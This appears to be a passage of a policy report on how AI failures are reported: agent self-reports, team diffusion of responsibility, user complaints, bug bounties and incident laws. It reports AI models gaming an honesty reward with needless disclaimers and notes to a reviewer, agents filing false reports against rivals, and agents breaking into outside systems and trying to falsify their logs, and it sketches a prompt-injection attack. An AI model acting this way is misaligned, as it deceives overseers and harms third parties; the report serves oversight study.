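Since the breach, OpenAI has been expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also plans to train models to be more honest about their actions and failures. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models for hacking to confirm beforehand that every task is solvable. These checks help, but OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task works as intended. Agents will keep running into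 broken tasks, and developers could use their reports to identify which ones to fix.

### When every agent leaves it to another

Many AI agents now work in teams, where each one can treat a problem as someone else's. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed. With Claude Mythos Preview, the software written by the team of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other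 models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

The researchers attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. On average across the models, single agents' software caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' software. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

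An AI model classified this behaviour from the transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome, so hindsight may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The same behaviour explained less of the gap in a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, so a developer could not have predicted how its teams would do on one task from how they did on the other.

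The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. With both changes, the share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team. Adding a group chat, having agents review one another's work, and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help.

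Requiring agents to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably help either, probably because an agent that runs only its own part of a program sees nothing to report. A team therefore needs someone whose job is to look at the whole system, as OpenAI did when its agents began working together across separate tests.

Reporting channels between agents can also invite abuse. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which competing agents filed false reports to get rid of their rivals.

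### When honesty earns a score

The main objection to training self-reports is that they become less informative once a model learns to write them for a reward. Anthropic encountered this problem in February 2026 while training Mythos Preview. The model kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments.

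Disclaimers can score well because a long enough list of possible faults will usually include the real one. Suppose that 1% of answers contain a serious fault, and that a model reports a fault in 90% of those and in 3% of sound answers. A report then has a 23% chance of being right. If the model learns to put a warning on every faulty answer and on 80% of sound ones, it misses no faults, but an answer with a warning has only a 1.2% chance of being faulty, compared with 1% for all answers.

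A grader can penalize needless warnings only if it can identify them, and it relies on the design model to do so. If an AI system doesn't report a failure that nobody anticipated, the grader will probably count the silence as honest, and it may even penalize a true warning. Developers can therefore train honesty directly only on failures they can check, and have to hope that it extends to others, as it did in the experiments by Li and by Dietz.

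Punishing a model for what it reports can also make it stop answering. *hacktrace* (2026) describes training runs that penalised a programming model when a signal based on its self-report indicated cheating. In some runs, the model stopped giving solutions at all, so it solved fewer problems honestly. People also withhold information when a regulator uses it for enforcement.

Honesty can also change during training. In one set of runs in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the share of honest responses fell from 37–51% to 4–15%, then slowly recovered. The recovery depended on whether the model's genuine attempts succeeded often enough before it largely stopped making them. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) also describes disclosure of failure as unstable under reinforcement learning. A developer that tests honesty only once could therefore get a misleading result.

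Defenders of self-reports answer that the damage comes from tying the report to the reward for the task, and that confessions are rewarded separately. Separating the rewards removes the reason to hide a cheat, but a model could still game the honesty reward by adding disclaimers. Anthropic does not say whether its honesty reward was separate from the task reward, so its failed run is not evidence for or against separating them.

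Dietz and colleagues go further and switch off the reporter's weights while the model works, so training the reporter cannot change how the model does its task. Developers can therefore make the reporter as cautious as they like. The method also worked on a model that researchers had trained to deny its exploits, but they had planted the exploits and knew which answers to check.

In a harder test, one team would plant a fault and another would train the reporter without knowing what the fault was. The teams would need to repeat the test as training continued and include models without faults, so that a reporter could not succeed by always reporting a fault.

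## How do users and outside researchers report AI failures?

A person reading an AI model's answer may notice a failure that the model does not detect and so cannot report. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents in Microsoft's database. In 2025, users of ChatGPT and Claude noticed serious faults that the developers' tests had missed.

### The update that people liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default AI model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users posted examples online, including some in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

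OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

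Users' approval misled OpenAI again before the release. The company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Results from OpenAI's standard behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users.

User approval had therefore helped both to shape the model and to judge it, so the evaluation could miss errors that approval had introduced. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine and gets a warm yes may well press thumbs-up, and the company would then record a dangerous answer as a success.

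OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to block a release based on its testers' judgement even when the metrics are good. This is sensible, but OpenAI did not say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases the new rule would delay.

The company also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of public posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support seem to have increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and anyone tracking them could have seen the increase almost immediately. The posts could not show how common such use was, but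 OpenAI could have used them to decide what to test.

### Complaints that pointed nowhere

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs that overlapped:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts.
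- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- In late August, new code exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The most likely next word sometimes disappeared from the options Claude was choosing between.

On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing error much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

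Anthropic's evaluations showed little of this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The complaints did not point to a single cause either, since each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if the user had not submitted them as feedback.

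A small fault can easily be missed in the total number of complaints, as an invented example shows. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 20% of answers from the wrong servers, and 800 out of 100,000 requests go to the wrong servers.

complaints = 1% × 99,200 + 20% × 800 = 992 + 160 = 1,152

Without the bug there would have been 1,000 complaints, and a 15% rise could pass for an ordinary bad week. At 16% misrouting there would be 4,040, which would be hard to miss. If every complaint included the server that handled the request, the company could compare complaint rates by server, see 20% on one and 1% on another, and find the fault while it was still small.

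Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and fixed the bugs during September. User reports led engineers to suspect that the compiler fault also affected Claude Opus 3. The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added that model to the affected models on 12 September. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations. It also planned to run them continuously on the live service and to develop better tools for tracing complaints without sacrificing privacy.

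Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its programming tool worse. One was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour away, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing its record of why it had done things. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Staff were often using a different version from the public's, and two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from them.

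### Ratings and descriptions

A thumbs-down records only that a user was unhappy. Ratings take a second, so a company gets many of them and can use them to detect a recent drop in satisfaction. But they can't reveal failures that users enjoy, and they don't distinguish one bug from three. To identify an unanticipated failure, engineers usually need a written description, such as "There was a Thai word in the middle of my English answer," which gives them something to search for.

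In 2026 Anthropic credited the discovery of its bugs to users who had sent feedback from inside the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Fortune (2026), however, reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to weeks of complaints, and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Customers who give up on a company may leave altogether, whereas a hospital nurse who gets no answer to her reports may stop writing them but still works on the ward. When a customer leaves, the company loses both the complaint and the person who would have noticed the next fault.

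### Where an outside researcher's report gets lost

Outside researchers who test AI systems can usually describe a failure well, but they have trouble getting the description to the right people. For example, a researcher might find that a sentence hidden in a web page can make an AI agent forward its user's email to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. She might then try it on agents from six companies and find that it works on all of them.

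She may find nowhere to send her report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, and found no public channel at 36% of them. For the companies that have one, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe what she would face. They compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and identified five recurring problems:

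- Many researchers do not know which channels exist, and the rules on anonymity and publication are often unclear. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.
- It is hard to tell what each system accepts. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but takes only three of them through its main programme for security flaws.
- The forms range from 7 fields to 53, and most still do not ask for details that engineers need, such as the version of the model and whether the reporter reached it through a website or another company's product.
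- Recipients seldom pass reports on. There is little sign that developers share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so the researcher has to fill in six forms.
- Few systems give guidance on evidence that is itself illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children that an AI model has generated.

Longpre and colleagues built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, to address these problems. It starts with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? A yes to the last one stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, which determine what the form asks next:

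| | Someone could use it maliciously | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has happened | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The email attack is a vulnerability until somebody uses it. If a chatbot has already told a patient the wrong dose by mistake, that is a real-world incident.

The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. It combines fixed categories with free text, so researchers can describe flaws that fit no category. When a researcher names the affected models, the software suggests sending the report to their developers and to security agencies and public databases for which it may be relevant. The researcher chooses the recipients, and the software sends each one a standard machine-readable version.

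This would save her a good deal of work, but nobody has yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, which helped improve the form but did not test what happens to a report after it is submitted. Easier reporting also means more reports to read, and some of the researchers warned that near-identical ones could flood the system.

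Sending a report to many recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten recipients has a 2% chance of leaking an unrepaired flaw, the chance of at least one leak is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). That risk may be worth accepting if several of the ten have the flaw in their own products, but probably not if most of them only keep records.

### What bug bounties pay for

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Piao and colleagues found one at 40% of the AI companies. Another 16% had a formal policy for accepting reports without paying for them. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned flaws specific to AI, and what they accepted varied a great deal by type:

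| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucinations, or made-up statements | 7 | 1 |

Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI excluded problems with a model's behaviour, arguing that they are not separate faults that engineers can fix directly. Bounties developed around software in which an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it, but no single line of code makes an AI model flatter its users.

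The exclusions still leave a large gap. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about them under these policies. Press coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, and some companies accept these complaints through another channel, usually without a reward.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, but OpenAI (2026) requires that a reported attack succeed at least 50% of the time. This limits the work of checking reports. An engineer who tries a 50% attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed, while a 5% attack needs 59 tries for a 95% chance. But a 5% attack, which the rule excludes, would still hijack about 500 agents if it were hidden on a page that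 10,000 of them read.

A bounty's rules, like any list of reportable events, omit failures that the system's designers did not anticipate, but some companies allow for unlisted problems. Hugging Face states that its categories are not exhaustive. OpenAI will consider an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to harm and the researcher can point to specific steps that would fix it. Someone reporting GPT-4o's flattery might have struggled to meet that test, even though restoring the old version did fix the problem.

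The rewards also favour failures that OpenAI has already described. The safety bounty pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, while a private programme offers $50,000 for a single prompt that defeats all of OpenAI's safeguards on a set of biological questions. The $50,000 reward is a good way to find new routes to a known danger, but it gives researchers little reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed.

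### Permission to test

Testing someone else's AI system can break its terms of use, and possibly the law. In a March 2025 policy brief, the research institute Stanford HAI said that AI companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws. None of the seven leading developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers.

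Researchers who look for conventional security flaws are better protected than those who look for other failures in AI systems. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking law against people doing security research in good faith. That policy did not clearly cover testing whether a chatbot is biased or encourages delusions. It also binds only prosecutors, so companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

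In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounties for other companies, published a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and protect the testers. Adoption is voluntary, so the more a company has to hide, the less reason it has to sign. Piao and colleagues found some kind of safe harbour in 67% of the policies they read that mentioned AI flaws, and in 18% of those that did not mention them.

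Without legal protection, careful researchers may avoid the most revealing tests, while less careful ones may just post their jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them as soon as the developer can.

### When one complaint means little and a thousand mean a lot

Most users will never file a formal report, and one person's bad experience may be a fluke. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system can report their experiences at any time. The organisation running the scheme looks for patterns as reports accumulate, and certain patterns trigger action. A bounty programme, by contrast, usually deals with each report separately. Dai and colleagues knew of no public aggregated reporting scheme for AI in mainstream use.

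The best-known example comes from vaccine safety. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of reports to the US vaccine reporting system helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single case could have revealed. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics later found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no resulting enforcement or legislation.

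Social media served as an informal reporting channel for GPT-4o's flattery. The flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny screenshots, so posts about it spread until OpenAI could hardly overlook them. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but didn't lead to change as quickly. Dai and colleagues suggest that this was partly because each account read as one person's story, although the problem was also harder to fix than a bad update.

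The main weakness of such a scheme is that some people complain more readily than others. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on loans, and one group makes up 5% of applicants but 20% of complaints about unfair treatment. The group's share of complaints is four times its share of applicants, and

4 = relative rate of the problem × relative willingness to report

where both are measured against the average applicant. If the group's members are four times as willing to report, they may be suffering no more unfairness than anyone else. But if the investigators can defend an assumption that no group is more than twice as willing to report as the average, then the problem must be at least twice as common in this group. Dai and some of her colleagues built a method on assumptions of this type. Its conclusions are only as good as the limit the investigators choose.

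Checking the reports repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run on new data every week, has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). The method therefore uses a test that keeps the total chance of a false alarm low no matter how often someone checks.

People can also game a public scheme, as when crowds leave hostile reviews of a film they have not seen. Too few people may use it if they don't know it exists or if reporting takes too long. A developer that runs its own scheme can act on the results immediately, but it can also ignore or hide them. An outside group has no such conflict of interest, but it usually depends on grants and cannot change the product. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching, and found that YouTube's own recommendations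 were disproportionately responsible. YouTube never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

Like Clio, even a well-run scheme would be little help with a failure that happens only once.

### What reaches the public databases

Public databases collect AI failures from across the industry. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor began building in 2018, modeled on aviation accident records. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the definition used for the OECD's monitor requires actual harm.

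In practice both depend heavily on the press. Journalists rarely cover failures that caused no harm, and they rarely learn of security flaws that a company repaired quietly. Misinformation is made to attract attention, so it is easy to find and probably over-represented. News reports also often describe what people did with an AI system rather than how the system failed. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using facial recognition that the city had banned. The entry matters to the public, but an engineer could not use it to find out which faces the software misidentifies.

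The databases hold only a tiny part of what companies know. By the end of 2024, the public AI Incident Database contained 1,130 incidents from across the industry. Microsoft alone had recorded hundreds of thousands involving generative AI by February 2024, but designers at other companies cannot read those records. Most of Microsoft's incidents were presumably faults and outages that injured nobody, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

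In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he had expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but they have not done so as he hoped. He mainly blames companies' fear of lawsuits. Laws that require developers to report to governments cover only the most serious cases. Many companies do keep what McGregor calls incident analogues, such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain much of the same information without describing it as harm.

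He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. Engineers would then learn what to change without the company creating a file that could be used against it in court. But lawyers can also block feedback, as they did in data breach investigations, and other companies would not learn from the incidents.

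## Which AI failures must be reported to governments, and which escape the rules?

California's requirement that AI developers report serious incidents had been in effect for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials said the break-in did not have to be reported.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

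- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. As in the law's whistleblower rules, this broadly means a danger to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

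New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same list. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day as New York's. It also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. Article 73 requires serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, to be reported to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its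 result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
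| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours from having good reason to believe one has happened; 24 hours for imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | In the Act, "without undue delay"; in the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
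| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Probably little effect before 2 December 2027 |

The last date is uncertain because the EU has changed its timetable. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed.

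All these deadlines start when a company notices or suspects an incident, so they don't make companies detect incidents sooner. Anthropic took 72 days to find Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police and 9 more to report it. The tip was not a reportable incident under any of these rules. Even if it had been, California's 15-day limit would not have made the report faster, and New York's 72-hour limit would have shortened the 81-day total by six days.

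### A legal list is also a design model

Legislators can list only failures that somebody has imagined, so a list of reportable events, like a set of alarms, can miss failures nobody anticipated. California's list focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophes and leaves out most of their precursors. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury, which might happen months later in another country.

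The reporting form has the same limit. California and New York both require it to include a field for the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. Someone who has seen something odd but cannot yet explain why it matters would have nothing to write in that field.

Legislators can add to the list of reportable incidents after an unanticipated failure, but California's law does little to prompt them. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) does more to prompt changes by having the office that receives the reports recommend changes to any part of the law in its annual report, starting in 2028.

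Lawmakers left some gaps deliberately. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that California lawmakers weakened a provision so that companies must report hacking incidents only when they cause physical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that New York's original bill covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a critical failure of controls or a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". The final version dropped this wording less than four months before the Hugging Face break-in. The drafters had therefore anticipated a similar event and decided not to require a report.

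### The break-in that did not count

At a state hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The likely reason is that nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights, and although OpenAI had lost control of its agents, nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

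The fourth kind of incident is the closest match, because some agents tried to falsify their own logs. The exception for tests might not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not to make agents deceive OpenAI. But the deception also has to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify how to judge that. A company that wants to avoid reporting can argue that the risk was no higher than before.

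OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta report in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify the office. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the break-in, for much the same reasons as California's. Guidance from the European Commission does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. OpenAI therefore told the EU about the break-in at least partly because the EU's rules were vague enough for a cautious company to read them broadly.

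It has since emerged that other AI agents broke into outside systems, and Fischer and Presta concluded on 30 November that none of these cases had clearly met the American states' definition. When OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached an Australian government website that held health insurance statistics, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised for this. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

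GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, lists independent researchers, the AI companies, victims and government evaluators as the sources from which the public learned of the recent incidents, but does not list mandatory reports.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging unfair business practices and a danger to the public. The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), though the state's own list did not include it. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

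### Failures with no single developer behind them

The laws also assume that it is clear who should file a report. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the EU's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose, although nobody had arranged it. Each company could examine its own algorithm and find it working as intended.

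Their other example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. If AI agents caused a crash like that today, California and New York would probably not require a report, because neither state's law counts a loss in the value of shares as property damage.

Harm can also build up from many small events. In 2025, state-linked hackers split an attack into innocent-looking tasks and had Claude carry them out. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that this would not clearly be reportable under the draft guidelines, since no single task was a serious incident. They want the guidelines to cover cumulative harm and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report it.

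Anyone can download an openly available AI model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see what it does. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) that changes its strategy as it spreads. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) considered this more worrying than the Hugging Face break-in.

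Suppose a small company builds a bookkeeping agent on a free model, and the agent starts paying fake invoices. The state laws don't require the company to report the failure, because it did not train a frontier model. The model's developer may never hear about it. The company's customers could file a report as members of the public, but both states let their offices decide whether to read public reports, while requiring them to review reports from developers.

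Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how independently an agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it. They would also spread the duty to report across the whole supply chain. Article 73 already does part of this, because it applies according to a system's use rather than the computing power behind it. A wider duty would cover many more failures, but it would also fall on thousands of small companies that have no safety staff.

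### Federal guidance without a federal duty

In September, the broadcaster CNA reported that no general federal law required US companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Older laws cover some cases. For example, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report break-ins by their AI agents.

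In October, the US government took several steps on incident reporting without passing a law. According to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a new White House task force told AI developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

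On 16 October three agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They were NIST, which sets federal technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their two main definitions:

- A control incident happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator has set. The limits can be explicit or implicit.
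- A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An incident can meet these definitions without hurting anyone or affecting anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in was clearly a control incident. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May was probably one too, so a company following this guidance could have reported it to the government about six weeks before the break-in.

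Hoefer's example is the Claude model that sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. The department processed none of them and its systems were never compromised, so this was not a cybersecurity incident in the usual sense, but it fits the new definition well.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. Anthropic had not forbidden Claude to submit forms, so whether Claude crossed a limit depends on how broadly one reads the word "implicit".

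Some failures still fall outside the rules. If an agent misbehaves because of a prompt injection, the guidance treats the action as instructed by the attacker, so it is not a control incident. GPT-4o's flattery is not one either, because the model only answered its users. NIST has begun to look at such cases. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed a category for harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Its examples include invented facts and flattery that feeds users' delusions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on this category.

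The guidance also tells companies what to do after an incident. They should keep time-stamped logs that agents cannot alter, preserve the model and its test environment for investigators, and look for the root cause. Both people and AI models from a different family should check the key facts. Using a different family might help with a problem Anthropic found, in which its monitor accepted as true Mythos 5's account of its surroundings. Before restarting the agents, companies should check that their new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

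Companies can then send what they have learned to NIST and the NSA. Under the guidance, they should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. This is the right focus for an unanticipated failure, but companies don't have to provide this information.

Congress is considering several bills. One would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Another would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

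### Ways to cover more failures

The simplest remedy is to add the latest unexpected failure to the list. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that the company had opposed the state's earlier safety bill in 2024. The proposed wording fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. It would not cover the visa applications or the false tip, because Claude did not get past any security or take confidential information in either case.

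GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, including those in training, testing and internal use. This would cover far more precursors. But the federal definition of a near miss requires a foreseeable or imminent risk, and people often cannot foresee where an unfamiliar event might lead. The duty to report would also be hard to enforce. Hospitals failed to report most of the harm the law covered, even when they had recorded it. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that an AI company had noticed something strange and failed to see that it mattered.

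A catch-all clause avoids the list. The federal definition of a control incident works like one because it covers any significant crossing of a limit, however the agent did it. As the basis of a legal duty, though, such a clause would reward careless companies, because a developer that forbids its agents 50 things will have more to report than one that forbids five. Adding implicit limits closes this loophole but makes the duty vaguer, and it is unfair to fine a company for not reporting something when nobody could tell whether it counted.

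A mixed system could use mandatory and voluntary reporting where each works best. Reporting would be mandatory for a short, precise list of failures, including any case in which an AI agent enters or alters an outside organisation's systems without permission. A regulator can enforce that requirement because the affected organisation has its own records. Everything else, including near misses and odd behaviour, would go through a voluntary, confidential channel with an open-ended question and some protection for the people who use it, much as in aviation.

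In the United States, AI companies must already report some failures to the states and can report voluntarily to NIST and the NSA. The mandatory rules are too narrow, and companies have little reason to report voluntarily. The FAA waives penalties for pilots who report, but National Law Review points out that the federal guidance does not address whether a company can keep its investigation out of court. The aviation model also has limits, since few railway companies joined NASA's rail version of its aviation reporting system.

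There are so few large AI developers that regulators could ask each one about failures it did not anticipate. Each large developer already sends California a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI models. The state could add a question about what the developer's agents had done that surprised its staff. If a developer answered "nothing" four times in a row, the state would have reason to follow up.

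A victim also needs to know whose agent was involved. Mission Local reports that agents took over a German website in May, but the connection to OpenAI came out only in September. GovAI therefore wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer and rules on which records developers must keep.

### The case against broad duties

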